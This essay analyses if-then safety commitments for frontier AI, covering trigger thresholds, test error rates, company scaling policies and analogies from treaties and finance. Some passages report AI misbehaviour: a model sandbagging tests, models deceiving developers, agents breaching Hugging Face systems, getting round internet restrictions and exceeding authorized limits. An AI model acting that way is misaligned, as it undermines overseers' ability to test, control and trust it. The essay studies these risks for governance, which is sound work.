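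The bill would also ban systems with what Casar calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Existing chatbots can write a convincing lie if a user asks for one, so a regulator would have to say how much deception counts. Karnofsky's trigger is much easier to turn into a test because it specifies a person, a budget and a chance of success. A regulator would also need someone to run the tests. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would have the Department of Energy set up a testing programme.

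One part of the Sanders–Casar bill reverses the if-then design. Development of the most advanced AI would stop at once and, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, resume only when a new federal department is fully staffed and has written safety rules. An ordinary if-then commitment lets developers continue if the test misses the danger, so the bill protects better against poor tests. But slow government hiring would prolong the pause, and Congress could extend it for years by failing to fund the department.

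An incident, such as an agent entering Hugging Face's systems without permission, is easier to verify than a capability. But a trigger based on incidents is useless as the main protection if the first incident might be catastrophic. It works better as a check on other triggers. For example, if a model causes a serious incident after passing its safety tests, a rule could require the developer to stop relying on those tests until someone has found out what they missed.

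A draft federal bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress would let the government block a model in an emergency, based on forecast harm. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that officials would have to foresee that the model might soon cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or badly injure more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of this kind to the Department of Commerce. Only that department could seek to block the model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington.

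Baker Botts notes that no AI incident disclosed so far has done $1 billion of damage or caused widespread deaths. But the test concerns foreseeable harm rather than past harm, so this does not settle whether it would have applied after the Hugging Face attack. The government could have argued that agents capable of breaking into one company might next break into a hospital network. OpenAI could have replied that nobody had shown a likely loss anywhere near $1 billion, and would probably have won.

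As Baker Botts describes it, the test sets a minimum size for the harm but no minimum probability. A 10 per cent chance of losing $1 billion is an expected loss of $100 million. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 trillion is an expected loss of $1 billion, ten times as much, yet a judge might call only the first risk foreseeable. That would be an odd result for a law aimed at catastrophes. Setting a minimum probability that falls as the possible harm grows would fix this, but judges would then have to rule on very uncertain estimates.

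### How far below the danger the trigger must be

A trigger set at the dangerous level of capability leaves no time to prepare. How far below that level it has to be depends on how often evaluators test, how long the safeguards take to put in place and how fast the capability grows.

Suppose evaluators test every 3 months, the safeguards take 5 months to build, and the capability doubles every 4 months. In the worst case, a model passes the trigger the day after a test. Evaluators find out 3 months later, and the safeguards are ready 5 months after that. The capability doubles twice in those 8 months, so the trigger must be no higher than a quarter of the dangerous level.

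In general, if *T* is the time between tests, *B* the build time of the safeguards and *d* the doubling time, the highest safe trigger is this fraction of the dangerous level:

2^(−(*T* + *B*)/*d*)

Other assumptions move it a long way.

| Change from the example | Highest safe trigger |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| Tests every month | 35% |
| Safeguards almost finished in advance, with 1 month of work left | 50% |
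| Capability doubles every 89 days | 15% |
| Response takes 24 months | 0.9% |

The last row shows why a trigger cannot rescue a slow treaty: few governments would accept so weak a model as evidence of danger.

If progress is regular, a low trigger has a fairly small downside. In the original example, the safeguards are ready between 0 and 3 months before the danger arrives, depending on when the model passes the trigger. If the doubling time lengthens to 8 months, the safeguards are ready at least 8 months early, which wastes some money. If it shortens to 3 months, they can be up to 2 months late. Being late is usually much worse than being early, so someone who is unsure about the doubling time should set the trigger lower than the formula gives.

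The trigger can be higher if the developer stops improving the model as soon as a test shows that it has reached the trigger. The capability can then grow unnoticed only for the 3 months between tests, so the trigger can be at 59 per cent of the dangerous level instead of 25 per cent. Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, used similar reasoning. According to the Carnegie Endowment paper, the company planned to test each time a model's effective compute (training compute adjusted for better training methods) had grown fourfold, and aimed for a sixfold buffer below the level of concern. Even if a model passed the threshold just after a test, some of the buffer would remain for growth while the next tests were under way.

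The trigger for publishing a model's weights has to have a wider margin, because it must allow for anything people might later do with the model. They can keep improving it with new tools and further training, and the developer cannot add safeguards afterwards.

The formula also assumes that the capability grows smoothly and that evaluators can measure it on a scale where they can identify a quarter of the dangerous level. Task length is such a scale. If the dangerous task would take an expert 64 hours, the trigger in the example is 16 hours, the point at which METR's time-horizon estimates become unreliable. There is no agreed scale for biological weapons. A new model can also jump past the trigger, as happened on Zero Energy between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successors.

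### False alarms and missed detections

A test can be wrong in two ways. It can flag a harmless model, perhaps because the model has memorized answers to similar questions in its training data. It can also miss a dangerous one, because the testers did not find the right prompts or give the model the tools that a real attacker would. Evaluators reduce the first error by keeping their test questions off the internet. They can reduce the second by bringing in people skilled at getting the best performance out of a model and giving them enough time.

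Suppose 1 in 20 models is dangerous, and a test flags 90 per cent of the dangerous models and 10 per cent of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous, and the test flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 harmless ones. Only 32 per cent of the flagged models are dangerous, even though the test is fairly good, because harmless models are much more common.

A second test can confirm the alarms. If it is as accurate as the first, its errors are independent, and the trigger requires a model to fail both tests, about 81 per cent of the alarms will be correct. But the number of dangerous models the trigger misses rises from 5 to between 9 and 10. Each extra condition makes an alarm more likely to be correct, but also makes the trigger more likely to miss a dangerous model.

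How to strike the balance depends on what each mistake costs. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, *M* the cost of a missed detection and *p* the probability that the model is dangerous. Acting is worthwhile if *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If missing a dangerous model would do 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the developer should act once the probability that the model is dangerous reaches 1 per cent. The threshold can be very low for a minor response, such as more testing, but should be higher for a disruptive one, such as halting a whole line of research. Developers therefore have good reason to set several thresholds, each with its own response, instead of a single alarm that stops everything.

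Some models behave differently when they are tested, which these calculations ignore. In 2024 Apollo Research, a British organization that tests AI systems, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet arithmetic problems along with a document saying that developers would remove its arithmetic skills if it did too well. The model deliberately got many answers wrong, which researchers call sandbagging. Sandbagging makes missed detections more likely, and repeating the test doesn't help much, because a model that sandbags one test is likely to sandbag the next. If two tests each miss 10 per cent of dangerous models, both will miss only 1 per cent when their errors are independent, but they may both miss the same 10 per cent when models recognize the tests.

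Evaluators can train the model on similar tasks and reward correct answers, which tends to bring out abilities it has been hiding. They can also compare its test results with what it does for ordinary users. These methods are better at showing whether a model can do something than whether it would choose to. A trigger based on ability is therefore safer than one based on good behaviour in a test, though a sufficiently capable model might defeat both.

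### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Astronomers have a working system of if-then thresholds. Before any particular asteroid was at issue, two international groups, the International Asteroid Warning Network and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, agreed on what should happen at each level of risk.

| Response | Minimum size | Chance of impact | Time to impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue a warning | 10 metres | Over 1% | Any |
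| Start preparing on the ground | 20 metres | Over 10% | Within 20 years |
| Start planning possible space missions | 50 metres | Over 1% | Within 50 years |

A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. Astronomers estimated that it was 40 to 90 metres across, large enough to destroy a city, and found that it might hit Earth on 22 December 2032. The estimated probability of impact passed 1 per cent on 27 January 2025, and the warning network issued its notice two days later. The mission planning group discussed the asteroid in early February and thought it too early to recommend a mission. NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1 per cent on 18 February. By 24 February, new observations had reduced it to 0.004 per cent.

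It was normal for the chance of impact to rise before it fell. Early observations leave a long stretch of space where the asteroid might be on the date of the possible impact. If the Earth takes up a hundredth of that stretch, the chance of impact is roughly 1 per cent. Better observations shorten the stretch, and as long as the Earth is still inside it, the chance goes up. Then one more observation usually shows that the Earth is outside it, and the chance falls to almost nothing.

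No impact was coming, but the system worked as it should. A threshold of 1 per cent will produce about 99 false alarms for each real impact. People can tolerate that because the response at 1 per cent is a notice, some meetings and more telescope time. The probability never reached 10 per cent, the threshold at which governments would start preparing for an impact. The possible impact was also nearly eight years away, so waiting a month for better data carried little risk.

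AI evaluators have a harder job than astronomers tracking asteroids. Astronomers can predict an asteroid's path from the laws of motion, but nobody has comparable equations for what a new model will be able to do. Unlike an asteroid, a model may also behave differently when it is being observed, and more testing may leave experts as divided as before. Developers can still attach undemanding responses to low thresholds without such equations. A developer could agree to share results with a government institute at one level of capability, tighten its security at the next and stop training at a third.

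### The World Bank's pandemic insurance

The World Bank's Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility shows how a precise trigger can still fail. The Bank created it after money arrived too slowly during the 2014 Ebola epidemic. In 2017 investors provided $425 million of cover for poor countries, $320 million through bonds and $105 million through related contracts. If an outbreak met the stated conditions, some or all of the investors' money would go to the countries. In return, the investors earned high interest, and donors including Japan and Germany paid the premiums.

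For a coronavirus, the conditions included at least 250 deaths, at least 20 of them in a second country, and a still-growing number of cases. Twelve weeks also had to pass from the start of the outbreak. The investors wanted conditions that nobody could manipulate, and the Bank wanted to reserve the money for severe outbreaks, so both had reason to avoid false alarms.

The first test of the insurance's conditions was an Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in August 2018. It killed more than 2,200 people, but very few of them died in other countries, so the insurance paid nothing. A separate cash fund, whose managers had more discretion, provided about $60 million.

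The WHO declared COVID-19 a global emergency on 30 January 2020, but the 12 weeks did not end until late March, and calculating whether cases were growing fast enough took until mid-April. On 27 April the Bank announced how it would divide $195.84 million, the most that the contracts allowed for a coronavirus, among 64 countries, an average of about $3 million each. By then there were more than 200,000 confirmed deaths worldwide.

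An outbreak whose cases double every week grows about 4,000-fold in 12 weeks, so a waiting period that looks short in a contract can cover most of the time in which money would slow the spread. Under the contracts, the insurance was never meant to pay for the first response, as the Bank could point out, but that is hard to reconcile with the reason for creating the facility.

The conditions were objective, public and legally binding, unlike those in most AI commitments. But they were poor triggers because they measured deaths, which come weeks after infections, and because all of them had to be met at once. An AI rule that required a tested capability, a confirmed incident and more than $1 billion of damage before anyone could act would have the same faults. The bonds expired in July 2020, and the World Bank did not replace them.

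## Whether if-then commitments hold when the condition is met

The World Bank's pandemic insurance paid out late, but once its conditions were met, the investors had to give up their money. Most if-then commitments in AI don't bind companies in this way. The company that makes the commitment usually also decides whether a model has reached the trigger and whether the safeguards are good enough, and it can rewrite the commitment if it dislikes the result.

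### Time inconsistency

In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained why a sensible government may not carry out its own best plan. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best one to announce today but not the best one to carry out later, even if nothing unexpected has happened. One of their examples is a government that wants to keep people from building on a flood plain. It can announce that it will never pay for flood defences, but if people build anyway, the defences become worth their cost because there are now houses to protect. People can foresee this, so the announcement does not stop them. Kydland and Prescott concluded that governments would often do better to follow rules that are hard to change than to choose what looks best each time.

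A developer's promise to pause has the same problem. The company benefits early, because employees and regulators trust it more and rivals may copy its policy, but it has to follow through later, when a model meets the condition for pausing and the company must stop while its competitors carry on.

Let *C* be what a pause costs the developer, *H* the expected harm to everyone if it does not pause, and *s* the share of that harm that falls on the developer itself. Let *K* be the damage to its reputation if people see it break its promise, and *v* the probability that they do see it. A self-interested developer keeps the promise only if

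*C* ≤ *sH* + *vK*

Suppose a pause would cost a developer 50, while going ahead would cause 100 of expected harm, a tenth of which would fall on the developer. Openly breaching its commitment would cost the developer another 20. Society would prefer the pause, but the developer would go ahead because doing so costs it 30 rather than 50. A fine of more than 20 would change its decision if everyone could see the breach. If the trigger is so vague that people would recognize a breach only half the time, the fine would have to be more than 60.

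Competition raises *C*, since a company that pauses can lose its lead. It can also weaken the case for pausing. If rivals would cause 60 of the 100 units of harm anyway, a pause that sacrifices 50 units of value prevents only 40 units of harm, and even a selfless developer might go ahead. The promise was then poorly suited to the circumstances. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a company broke its promise for this reason or because keeping it would have hurt its own interests too much.

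### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement prepared for the British government, the company called its commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy. Anthropic would stop scaling up its models, or delay releasing them, whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for their level of capability. The policy grouped these requirements into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and defined ASL-2 for the models of the time and ASL-3 for the next level of risk. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, an approach it compared to "building the airplane while flying it".

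OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, and Google DeepMind published a similar policy within months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries promised to publish thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. But each company chose its own thresholds, the text contained no penalties, and several companies missed the publication deadline, a summit in Paris in February 2025.

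Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy in October 2024, and its policy page still lists the lapses it found (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late, some tests had left out basic methods of getting the best performance from a model, and in one field the tests were not designed to establish the promised sixfold safety buffer. These are small failures, and few companies would have volunteered them. But Anthropic responded mostly by relaxing the rules. It lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, saying the shorter one had led to rushed work.

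Anthropic also weakened a trigger in October 2024. The first version of its policy automatically required stricter safeguards for a model able to survive and copy itself without human help. The revised version required only more tests and faster preparation. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company had concluded that these abilities, at the level it first chose, did not justify ASL-3.

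The first trigger that led to expensive safeguards came in May 2025. Anthropic had not shown that its newest model would significantly help someone with basic technical training make a biological or chemical weapon, but it could not rule this out. It put the ASL-3 safeguards in place as a precaution. These included classifiers, AI systems that screen users' questions and the model's answers for dangerous content.

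This is good evidence that a voluntary commitment can work. Anthropic acted on an uncertain result when it could have used the uncertainty as an excuse not to, and it says the policy had already pushed it to develop better classifiers. The episode also shows the weakness of letting a company set and judge its own standards. On 14 May, the same month, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered attacks by sophisticated insiders. The company called this a minor revision, and no outsider had to approve it.

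### Why Anthropic dropped the unconditional pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 replaced it on 24 February 2026. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic still pledges to delay development, but only in certain situations that depend on its rivals.

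Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons in its announcement. The thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so those tests no longer settle whether the risk is low or high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

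The second reason is political. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would help it persuade governments and other companies to act, but governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness. Finally, a single company may be unable to provide the safeguards that later levels require. Anthropic cites a report by the research organization RAND that found that security against top-priority operations by the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

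Anthropic adds that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. It concedes that this had not yet happened.

These reasons rest only partly on things Anthropic learned after 2023. The ambiguity was a real discovery, although in May 2025 it had not stopped the company from acting. The slow response of governments was at least partly a surprise, but Anthropic says it already recognized in 2023 that one company might be unable to put the later safeguards in place alone, and hoped that governments would be helping by then. Competition was not a surprise. A company that makes an unconditional promise while relying on that kind of hope is taking a risk that readers of the promise may not notice.

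On 10 February 2026, two weeks before it withdrew the unconditional pledge, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". The withdrawal therefore came shortly before keeping the pledge might have required a large sacrifice. Time inconsistency would explain this, but an honest company that realized it could not keep its word would do the same, and ought to say so early. The public record does not show which explanation fits better.

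Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected the move away from "binding ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus did to resist the Sirens, to upset some people. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones, but he accepted that people could easily have got a different impression.

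That defends Anthropic against the charge of breaking its word, but it concedes much of the critics' case. If the company could always withdraw the pledge, then employees, supporters and politicians who relied on it had less protection than they thought. Anthropic also never had to keep its promise to pause when pausing would have been hardest. GovAI, a research organization, takes a middle position in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It prefers frankness about constraints to pledges that a company will not keep, but worries that other developers may use the change as an excuse. It also notes that the new system still relies largely on the company's reports about itself.

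Those reports do contain more than before. Anthropic must now publish an account of its models' overall risk every three to six months, and must explain its decision if it goes ahead partly because rivals would pose a danger whether or not it did. It must also get an outside review when a report covers "highly capable" models and leaves out important information. For now, a model counts as highly capable if it could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

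METR found that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled in speed, which comes close to meeting this definition. But METR used a more recent baseline than the definition does, and progress on such tasks is not the same as overall progress. Anthropic can reasonably argue that the definition has or hasn't been met, and it makes the decision. It also keeps changing the text, and the July edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) was already version 3.4.

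### OpenAI and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains an unusually plain if-then rule. If a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards good enough for that level. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a broad goal. A committee of senior staff advises on whether a model has reached that level, and OpenAI's leadership decides. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized the Critical threshold for sounding extremely high and the High threshold below it for being vague.

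A model reached it sixteen months later. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in GPT-6 Astra, which it had not yet released. It paused any work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use in which the model could act through software tools.

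By then OpenAI had already stopped other work because of the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it immediately paused the use of its frontier models on research computers wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and held back its largest planned training run. These measures took substantial resources, since the new monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors.

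On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical and said its safeguards were sufficient for release. The company began the rollout two days later and at first limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

After an agent got round internet restrictions during a training run on 20 September, OpenAI announced a broad pause in training and testing its most capable models with tools. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests. Anthropic had halted outside cyber evaluations in August and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

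| Step in 2026 | What seems to have caused it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI stops tool use by frontier models on research computers (July) | The Hugging Face attack |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning for two weeks | Mainly the attack |
| OpenAI pauses Astra work without stricter controls (7 August) | The written threshold |
| OpenAI holds its largest training run until 28 August | Both |
| Anthropic pauses evaluations and some training (August) | Mainly the discovery of its own incidents |
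| OpenAI limits access to Astra's cyber abilities (September) | The written threshold |
| OpenAI pauses most tool use in training and testing (September) | The incident of 20 September |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | A test result and a judgement about it |

This sorting is partly guesswork, because the companies wrote the explanations and often gave several causes. In Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI insists that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the attack. Still, the broadest stops came after incidents. That fits the formula above, because an incident draws outsiders' attention, which raises both *v* and *K*.

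The written rule would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because Astra played no part in it and OpenAI had never classed an earlier model as Critical. OpenAI's monitoring did not cover every training run and test in which models used tools. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its released products would have stopped the attack, but the agents were in a test that did not use those safeguards.

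Between 7 August and 1 September, OpenAI continued some Astra training under stricter controls, although it suspected that the model was Critical. OpenAI can argue that its rule required a halt only after a firm finding, and that it had specified the safeguards by then. That is a fair reading of the text, but it lets a company avoid the halt by finishing its safeguard standards before its assessment. This does no harm if the standards are good, since the rule is meant to ensure that safeguards are ready in time. But OpenAI wrote the standards and judged its own compliance while it was eager to launch a product. It had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, yet it was still rewriting the framework in mid-August 2026.

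OpenAI's commitment required safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but gave no numerical threshold. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of cyber jailbreak attempts, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding within eight tries. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other defences besides the model's refusals, including classifiers and checks on suspicious accounts. The refusal rate could support either release or further delay, depending on how well those defences work.

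The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is more encouraging, because OpenAI gave up a planned launch over what it found in its own tests. But there was no published rule for how often a model had to stay within its limits, so the decision depended on who was in charge and how much attention the recent incidents had drawn.

### Old thresholds and new ones

Some critics think developers passed the important thresholds long ago. They propose "retroactive" if-then commitments, in which developers ask what they would have promised in, say, 2020, and do it now. Many people in 2020 would have agreed to stop if an AI deceived its developers or pretended to share their aims. Models have since done both in experiments. On this view, developers should pause until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and developers have adopted them.

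This exercise is useful for anyone who has got used to reports of misbehaving models. It does not show that anyone broke a promise, because nobody had made these promises, and it is easy to choose the list in hindsight. Somebody in 2020 might also have listed a machine that could pass for a human in conversation, which few people would now consider a reason to stop. Anthropic's trigger for self-copying models may have been a similar mistake. The exercise is more convincing when the original worry still applies. Deception, for example, still makes safety tests less reliable, and nobody has found a reason since 2020 to think it harmless.

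A company that revises a threshold should explain what it has learned, and should do so before testing the model that might cross the threshold, because a change made after the test deserves much less trust.

People also disagree about whether the whole approach was a political mistake. In the discussion below Karnofsky's post, one critic argued that politicians had shown more interest in direct regulation than in if-then rules. He cited proposals to make developers liable for harm and to stop data centre construction, and said he had seen no credible plan for a law that took effect when a model failed a capability test. He thought the effort that went into evaluations and company policies should have gone into telling politicians plainly about the danger.

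The reply was that attempts to slow AI directly had achieved almost nothing, while testing for dangerous abilities and responding to them had changed how companies behave and influenced legislation. California, New York and the European Union now expect large developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk.

Direct restrictions have more vocal public support, as the local votes against data centres in November 2026 showed, though many of those voters were worried about electricity bills. The if-then approach has led to more enacted law, but those laws mainly require companies to write and publish policies. SB 1047 was vetoed and the federal bills stalled, so neither approach had produced a binding stop by December 2026.

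### Making a promise bind

Governments have tried to solve the same problem among themselves. Countries that share the euro all benefit if everyone keeps budget deficits low, but in a recession each is tempted to borrow more. Under the Stability and Growth Pact of 1997, a deficit above 3 per cent of GDP starts a procedure that can end in a fine. Germany had wanted automatic penalties, but France and others insisted that finance ministers should decide whether to impose them.

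By 2003 France and Germany had both broken the limit. The European Commission, the EU's executive, recommended the next step towards penalties, but on 25 November the ministers declined to take it and suspended the procedure. Neither country could vote on that step in its own case, but each could vote on the other's. In 2004 the European Court of Justice ruled that the ministers had no right to suspend the procedure in the way they did, but it could not force them to adopt the Commission's recommendation. In 2005 governments loosened the pact.

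The EU's Stability and Growth Pact had a numerical trigger, public statistics, an outside body to examine them and large fines in law, but enforcement failed because every step needed the votes of governments that might soon want the same leniency. In 2011 the EU changed the rule so that penalties the Commission recommends take effect unless a large majority of governments votes against them. Five years later, when Spain and Portugal failed to correct their deficits, the Commission recommended fines of zero.

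The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran used a stronger version of the reversed default. The UN Security Council lifted its sanctions on Iran, but Western governments feared that Russia or China would veto restoring them if Iran broke the agreement. The Council therefore adopted a "snapback". If a party to the agreement reported a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Russia or China could not prevent this with a veto, because a veto could only block the resolution to keep the sanctions lifted.

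Britain, France and Germany notified the UN Security Council on 28 August 2025 that Iran was not meeting its commitments under the 2015 nuclear deal. A resolution to keep UN sanctions on Iran lifted won only four of the Council's 15 votes. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also won four, and the sanctions returned at the end of September.

Even so, a government had to choose to trigger the snapback. Iran had been exceeding the agreed limits on uranium enrichment since 2019, but the three governments acted only weeks before their right to trigger it expired. When the United States tried to use the snapback in 2020, after leaving the agreement, most Council members denied that it still had the right. Russia and China also rejected the 2025 notice, and no legal mechanism can make an unwilling government enforce sanctions.

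| Remedy | EU deficits, 2003 | Iran, 2025 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside judge | Commission advised; governments decided | Any party to the agreement could give notice | Reviewers may comment; the company decides |
| Automatic effect | No | Yes, after 30 days | No |
| Legal penalty | Fines that nobody imposed | Return of sanctions | Small fines in some places |
| Public reporting | Official statistics | International inspectors' reports | Mostly the companies' own reports |

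Anthropic's system of outside review resembles the European one before 2011. Reviewers get a nearly complete report and publish their criticism, and the trust that helps to oversee the company has been able to request a review since April 2026. But the chief executive and another senior officer still decide whether to go ahead, with approval from the board and the trust in some cases. Public criticism discourages bad decisions but doesn't prevent them, and France and Germany showed that a determined government can withstand a lot of it.

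Legal penalties can also be too weak to hold companies to their original commitments. California's law requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation, a small sum for a company such as Anthropic, which raised $65 billion in one funding round. The law also lets developers rewrite their frameworks if they publish their reasons. A law of this kind holds a company to its current promise rather than its original one, and gives it a reason to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework to explain how it meets its legal duties, while its Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond them. Any stricter promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework may be hard to enforce. Legislators could avoid this problem by writing minimum safeguards into the law.

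If-then commitments could instead work like the snapback. Work on a model that reached a trigger would stop after a fixed period unless outside evaluators agreed that it could continue. The company would then have to make the case for continuing, rather than others having to persuade it to stop. The evaluators should not depend on the industry for money, and more than one body should be able to start the process. Otherwise the discretion would move to the evaluators, as it moved to the Commission.

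False alarms do more harm when a commitment takes effect automatically. In the earlier example of a fairly good test, only about a third of the flagged models were dangerous, so an indefinite halt after every alarm would usually be a mistake. A 30-day hold would be easier to accept. If task length doubles every four months, a rival that kept working would gain about 19 per cent in task length during the hold.

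## Commitments that depend on what rivals do

A 30-day hold sets a developer back much less if its rivals stop work too. A reciprocal commitment therefore binds one party only if named others bind themselves as well. It depends on what other people do, whereas an ordinary if-then commitment depends on a fact about AI, such as what a model can do. Anyone can check whether the others have signed, but it is harder to find out whether they comply.

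A treaty can combine both conditions. Suppose it binds nobody until the United States and China have both ratified it. After that, members must test their models and report the results, but they can keep training until evaluators find a model able to escape human control. Every member must then stop training models that powerful. A government that doubts the danger can sign because it does not expect to have to stop. One that distrusts its rival can also sign, since it will never have to stop alone. But if the danger arrives before both countries have ratified, the treaty does not require anyone to act.

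### The assurance problem

People face an assurance problem when each would most like everyone to hold back, but would rather race than hold back alone. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a preprint from the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models an AI race between two players. In the case called "Trust", both prefer to pause, but each fears that the other will take advantage.

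The same problem can arise among five developers. Suppose each pause makes all five safer, and the last pause matters most because one reckless developer can cause a disaster. With one, two, three, four or five developers paused, the total added safety is worth 1, 2, 4, 7 or 12 units to each of the five. Each paused developer also loses 1 unit of business to every rival that doesn't pause.

| Developers paused | Result for each paused developer | Result for each of the others |
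|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −3 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 7 |
| 4 | 6 | 11 |
| 5 | 12 | – |

A joint pause is the best outcome for everyone, better even than carrying on while the other four pause. But a developer that pauses alone loses 3. Suppose it thinks the other four will either all pause, with probability *x*, or all carry on. Pausing is the better choice only if

12*x* − 3(1 − *x*) > 11*x*

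which means that *x* must be above 75 per cent. Five developers who all want a joint pause may therefore never get one.

Now suppose they can sign a public pledge that binds only once all five have signed. The first to sign carries on as before until the fifth signs, so it loses no business by signing early. It gets 12 if the others sign; otherwise it gets 0, the same as if it had refused. Signing is now worthwhile even if there is only a 1 per cent chance that the others will sign.

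The pledge also stops a developer from leaving the sacrifice to others. A developer that refuses releases the other four from their pledges, so it gets 0 rather than 11. It gets 12 if it joins.

In practice, lawyers have to draft these pledges, and investors may infer something about a company's plans from its signature. A pledge also needs a deadline. Otherwise, a company that signs this year may be bound five years later in very different circumstances.

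### One refusal and lower thresholds

If a pledge binds only once all five developers have signed, a single refusal blocks it. If each developer has an independent 90 per cent chance of signing, all five will sign only 59 per cent of the time. At least four will sign 92 per cent of the time, so a pledge that binds once four have signed is much more likely to take effect.

With four bound, each of them gets 6, far better than 0. The fifth gets 11 by staying out and 12 by joining, so it still has a reason to join, but a weaker one than before. A developer that values complete safety at 10 instead of 12 would sign if the pledge depended on its signature, since 10 is better than 0, but would stay out if the other four were going to pause anyway, since 11 is better than 10. A lower threshold therefore protects the pledge from a single refusal, but it tempts less committed developers to stay out.

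If the pledge binds once three parties have signed, those three get 2 each and the two outsiders get 7 each. An outsider that joins alone gets 6, so it will join only if it trusts the other to follow, and the two face the assurance problem again. If the pledge binds at two signatures, the signatories are worse off than with no pledge. These numbers are invented, but anyone who drafts such a pledge has to estimate the level of participation at which restraint would leave the signatories worse off.

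### Entry-into-force rules

Treaties use the same device. Most specify how many countries, or which ones, must ratify before the treaty binds any of them.

| Agreement | What has to happen first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 11 ratifications, covering two thirds of world consumption of the gases | In force January 1989 |
| Nuclear test-ban treaty, 1996 | Ratification by 44 named countries | Not in force |
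| Kyoto Protocol on climate change, 1997 | 55 ratifications, covering 55 per cent of industrialized countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990 | In force February 2005 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Any 50 ratifications | In force January 2021, without any nuclear-armed country |

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty shows how a demanding rule can keep an agreement from taking effect. Its negotiators listed 44 countries that had nuclear power or research reactors, and required all of them to ratify the treaty before it could enter into force. India said during the negotiations that it would not sign, but they kept it on the list. By 2025 more than 170 countries had ratified the treaty, but nine of the 44 had not. India, Pakistan and North Korea had never signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel had signed without ratifying, and Russia had withdrawn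 its ratification in 2023, saying that it was matching the American position. Members can meet to encourage the others to ratify, but they cannot waive the rule.

This was likely from the start, because each of the 44 countries had a veto. Even if each had an independent 95 per cent chance of ratifying, the chance of all 44 ratifying would be only about 10 per cent.

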